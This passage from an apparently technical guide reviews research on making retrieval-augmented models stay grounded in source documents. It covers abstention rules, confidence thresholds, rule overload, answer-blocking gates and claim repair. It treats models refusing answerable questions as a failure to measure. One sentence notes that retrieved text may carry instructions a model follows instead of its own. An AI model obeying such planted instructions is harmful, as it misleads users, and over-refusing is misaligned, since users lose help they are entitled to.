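With the abstention rule, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of questions when it was misleading. Of those answers, 63% gave the planted wrong answer and 3% gave the right one. The share of misleading questions answered ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that swapping in a wrong answer in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two facts, which makes the change easier to notice.

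Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading text as a failure, but a test of grounding would count the planted answer as correct. The abstention rule depended only on whether the text contained enough information, and it did. The third of answers that matched neither the planted answer nor the right one are more worrying for grounding, since most of them probably had no support in the text.

The abstention rule also suppressed correct answers, which the last column does not show. With supportive text, the rule turned 378 answers into refusals, and 173 of those answers had been right.

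The two memory checks blocked most misleading answers but also many good ones. With Llama on Natural Questions, the contradiction check lost 30.5% of right answers when it relied on the model's memory, but only 1.1% when Setiawan gave it the true answer instead. So most of those losses came from the model's unreliable memory. Either check would be harmful at Tilbury Pumps. If the model's remembered answer is line managers, the check will block the correct answer about the payroll office. It also can't catch the outdated allowance of 23 days.

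These are small models giving short answers, and Setiawan doesn't recommend the memory checks for real use. But in MISLEADQA, Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in models of up to 32 billion parameters, especially when the false passage came first. The only reliable remedy for a false document is to correct it or keep it out of the prompt.

### When the instruction changes nothing

Some instructions have almost no effect even though the model has the information it needs to follow them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models questions without documents and stated the scoring in the prompt. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100. A model should answer at $\lambda = 100$ only if it is more than 99% sure, by the same calculation as for the clause on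 declining. The models answered almost every question at every penalty.

The researchers then added an instruction to abstain if the stated confidence was too low. Abstention barely changed. Confusion about the task is unlikely to explain this, because the prompt now described the required behaviour directly.

A program did better by enforcing the threshold after the model had replied. It read the stated confidence and replaced every answer below the threshold with an abstention. These are scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for penalties of 10 or more, divided by $1+\lambda$ to make them comparable:

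| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the enforced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

These gains are large, but all four models still scored below zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Enforcement helped mostly by stopping the models from answering. It worked poorly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was often highly confident in wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a somewhat easier set of science questions, three of the ten models scored slightly above zero with the threshold enforced.

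The small models in Setiawan's study had the same problem with stated confidence. When they answered from memory, their stated confidence averaged about 91%, so moving the cut-off anywhere between 0 and 80% changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

Other instructions about abstention have worked much better. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, refusals depended strongly on a threshold stated in the prompt. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that describing when a model should abstain could raise abstention without significantly reducing replies to answerable questions. This may be because a penalty requires the model to work out its own threshold, whereas these prompts supplied a number or a description. If a clause has no effect, it is worth trying a more concrete one before concluding that the model can't follow it.

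### When rewording changes which questions fail

An error rate can stay the same while the errors move to different questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models on eight sets of factual questions, each with several versions of the prompt. It defines "ambiguity" as the share of questions on which at least two versions led to different answers.

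When only the order of the answer options changed in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored about 35% on every version, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but its answer changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate, but its answer changed on only 31.0%. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a program paraphrased the text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 48% and changed its answer on 42.3% of the questions.

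Adding more versions can only raise ambiguity, so these percentages depend partly on how many the researchers used. They also didn't check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, and none of the tests involved a grounding instruction. But the lesson about measurement applies to any prompt. Suppose two wordings of a grounding instruction each give 90 ungrounded answers on 1,000 questions, and 30 of those questions are the same. McNemar's test finds no difference because 60 questions switch in each direction, yet 150 questions fail under at least one wording. A tester who needs a particular answer to be safe should try several wordings of that question.

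Searching for documents adds another source of variation. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search, more answers became consistently correct, but many questions that the model had consistently failed to answer correctly now got answers that changed with the question's wording. The search matched words, so paraphrases of a question brought up different documents, much more often for questions with unstable answers.

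At Tilbury Pumps, a search for "annual leave" might return the 2026 policy, while "days off" returns the one from 2023. The grounding instruction can't affect this, because the search usually happens before the generator reads the instruction. To find out why an answer changes with the wording of the question, the tester can save the passages from one search and use them with every wording. If the answers then agree, the problem is in the search.

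### When the prompt has too many rules or too much text

Real prompts also contain rules about tone, format, language and privacy, and each added rule can make the others less effective. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored a 2025 test in which models had to write reports containing specified keywords. The 24 model configurations followed 92% to 100% of the instructions when there were 10, but 7% to 69% when there were 500. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in the original test stayed steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

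Even a model that reliably follows each rule is much less likely to follow all of them at once. If it follows each rule independently 98% of the time, it follows all of 5 rules about 90% of the time, but all of 80 rules only about 20% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that success on all the instructions together fell more than success on individual ones. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a test of five models with 10 to 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however the prompt presented them.

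Part of the fall comes from conflicting rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that the average conflict between pairs of instructions increased as the number of instructions grew. In the leave assistant's prompt, "give complete and helpful answers" could easily conflict with "add nothing that the policy doesn't state". Shortening the prompt won't help much if both instructions remain.

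Most of this research measures compliance with keyword and format rules, which a program can check. Compliance with a ban on outside knowledge may hold up better or worse. *Instruction Capacity* describes an encouraging result from another kind of load, under which compliance with format requirements fell by 2% to 21%, most of all for requirements about the end of an answer, but compliance with prohibitions hardly changed. If this carries over, compliance with the ban would fall less than compliance with a request for a citation at the end.

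Context length matters as well as the number of rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the context grew. More text can also make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. Thakur and colleagues found that repeated searching reduced correct abstention in DECLINECRAFT.

Long answers have a similar effect. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models had to write up to 500 sections, some with special requirements. In the 500-section test, 100 sections had these requirements, and no model got more than 40 of them right. The leave assistant's short replies avoid this problem, but a model that writes a long report from a contract might keep to its source at the start and depart from it later. It is safer to generate such a report in parts and repeat the instruction for each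 one.

Repeating the instruction at the end can help in ordinary prompts too. *Instruction Capacity* reports that this often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. For a grounding instruction, this means repeating a short version after the document, just before the model answers.

Retrieved text can also contain instructions of its own, and the model may follow those instead of the grounding instruction.

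### Blocking an answer with a gate

A check outside the prompt doesn't depend on the model's obedience. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate, a program that blocks an answer if it seems poorly supported. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1: how far three answers to the same question agree ($A$), how similar the answers are when the question is reworded ($P$), and what share of the answer's content words appear in the context ($C$). It blocks the answer if

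$$1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55.$$

The test had only 50 questions, ten of each type. One type was answerable. In the other four, the context had no answer, the context had related text but not the answer, the sources conflicted, or the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. A perfect system would therefore abstain on 80% of the questions. Each table cell gives the percentages for accuracy, errors and abstention, in that order. Correct abstentions count as accurate.

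| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 50 / 50 / 30 | 62 / 38 / 42 | 70 / 30 / 50 |
| Instruction only | 94 / 6 / 76 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 |
| Gate only | 76 / 24 / 56 | 80 / 20 / 60 | 82 / 18 / 62 |
| Both | 96 / 4 / 78 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 |

Most of the effect came from the instruction. Adding the gate changed nothing for the two GPT-4o models and corrected one answer, worth two points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results give little evidence that the gate adds anything to a good instruction, although Hintsanen concludes that neither method was enough alone. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a true error rate of 7% could still make no errors on the 40 questions that called for abstention.

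The gate was more useful for a model that often failed to follow the instruction. In a second test, with 100 questions and no context, the instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo decline only 62, while the gate blocked all 100. However, a simpler program could have detected the empty context.

The gate's main weakness is consistent error. It missed 7 of the 10 conflicts between sources for both GPT-4o models, because each model consistently answered from one source. Scores of $A = 0.67$, $P = 0.46$ and $C = 0.26$ are enough to pass. An invented carry-over rule with no support in the policy would pass if the model repeated it word for word each time, since $A$ and $P$ would both be 1. "All staff get 23 days" would also pass, because nearly all its words are in the document.

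Ganesh and colleagues found that scores from four common methods of detecting false answers separated stable answers from unstable ones more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. A check based on repeated answers can therefore catch guesses, but it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

Hintsanen's combined system needs about 22 model calls per question. For the leave assistant, it would be more sensible to compare each claim directly with the policy, using far fewer calls.

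### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

Blocking a whole answer because of one unsupported claim also discards the supported ones. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tried to repair the answer instead in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages.

A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and Qwen2.5-32B compared each claim with the source. The researchers then tried three ways of repairing the 3,014 claims that failed:

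- Delete the claim.
- Replace it with a sentence from the source, or delete it if no sentence passes a second check.
- Rewrite it, and fall back on the other two methods if the rewrite fails the check.

For example, according to one answer, a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement could go badly wrong, as in another answer, where it replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu.

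Three models judged the repaired answers. The table gives the percentage of them in which each judge found unsupported content, and the share of claims that remained.

| | Original | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Judged by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

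Deletion ranked first and rewriting last under all three judges, but the size of the benefit varied greatly between them. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points with Qwen as judge and by 4 with Gemma. The "rewrite" method also deleted more than half of the claims it was meant to repair, so the comparison is only partly a test of rewriting.

Correcting for the judges' mistakes would be difficult here because their error rates probably changed with the repair. Qwen had judged 74.4% of the answers without marked errors to be ungrounded. If deletion had fixed every marked error and Qwen's error rate had stayed the same, the share of repaired answers it judged ungrounded should have fallen only to about 74%. It fell to 54.4%. Deletion may have removed real errors that people had missed, but it also shortened the answers, which left less text for a judge to flag.

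The repair also removed good material. Of the flagged claims that could be matched to the human marks, people had marked only 40% as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers in which people had found nothing wrong. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete or useful, and they point out that a system can improve its grounding score just by deleting more.

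Each answer requires one detector call, and each flagged answer also requires about nine claim checks, plus any rewriting. Errors the detector misses are not repaired, and it missed 203 of the 943 answers with marked errors. The detector also needs testing across training runs. The researchers trained the 7B and 13B versions five times each, and one run at each size produced unusable output. Among the usable runs, the 13B version's lead was too small to be reliable.

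If an instruction leaves 9% of answers ungrounded and a detector catches 78% of those, about 2% would remain. This assumes that errors which survive the instruction are as easy to catch as any others. They may be harder to catch, because the detector can make the same mistakes as the generator. Testing the whole system avoids relying on this assumption.

### From an observed failure to the next thing to try

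The remedy depends on where the error began. Before changing anything, the tester should save the full prompt that led to a failed answer, including the retrieved passages, and run it again several times. After each change, the tester should rerun questions the model previously answered correctly.

| Observed failure | Likely cause | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The answer adds plausible facts, such as public holidays | The instruction doesn't forbid them, or the fine-tuning targets contained such additions | Ban outside facts explicitly, then check the training targets claim by claim |
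| The model invents a rule that the text lacks | The clause on declining is missing, vague or ineffective on this model | Give a direct instruction with a concrete condition, then train on unanswerable questions |
| The model states a false rule that is in the text | The document is wrong or out of date | Correct the document, since stricter wording can't help |
| The model uses last year's policy | The search returned a near miss | Filter by date before the model sees the passages, and tell it to check the year |
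| The model turns "full-time staff" into "all staff" | It misread the right passage | Ask for the relevant sentence before the answer, and check each claim against it |
| The model declines questions that the text answers | The clause is too strict, or training had too many unanswerable questions | Compare a milder clause with the current one, and adjust the training mix |
| The answer changes when the employee rewords her question | The search returns different passages, or the model is unsure | Repeat the test with the same passages, and fix the search if the answers then agree |
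| The instruction works in a short prompt but fails in the full one | Too many rules, conflicting rules or too much text | Remove or merge rules, and repeat the grounding instruction after the document |
| The model keeps repeating an earlier mistake | Its previous reply is still in the conversation | Supply the document from the start, and test in a new conversation |
| A fine-tuned model behaves the same without the instruction | Training produced a fixed habit | Add the same questions with different instructions and targets |
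| The error rate falls but answers become thin | The change removes good claims along with bad ones | Measure missing information and needless refusals as well |
| Two judges disagree about the improvement | At least one judge makes many errors, or its errors changed with the answers | Have people label replies from both versions without knowing which is which |
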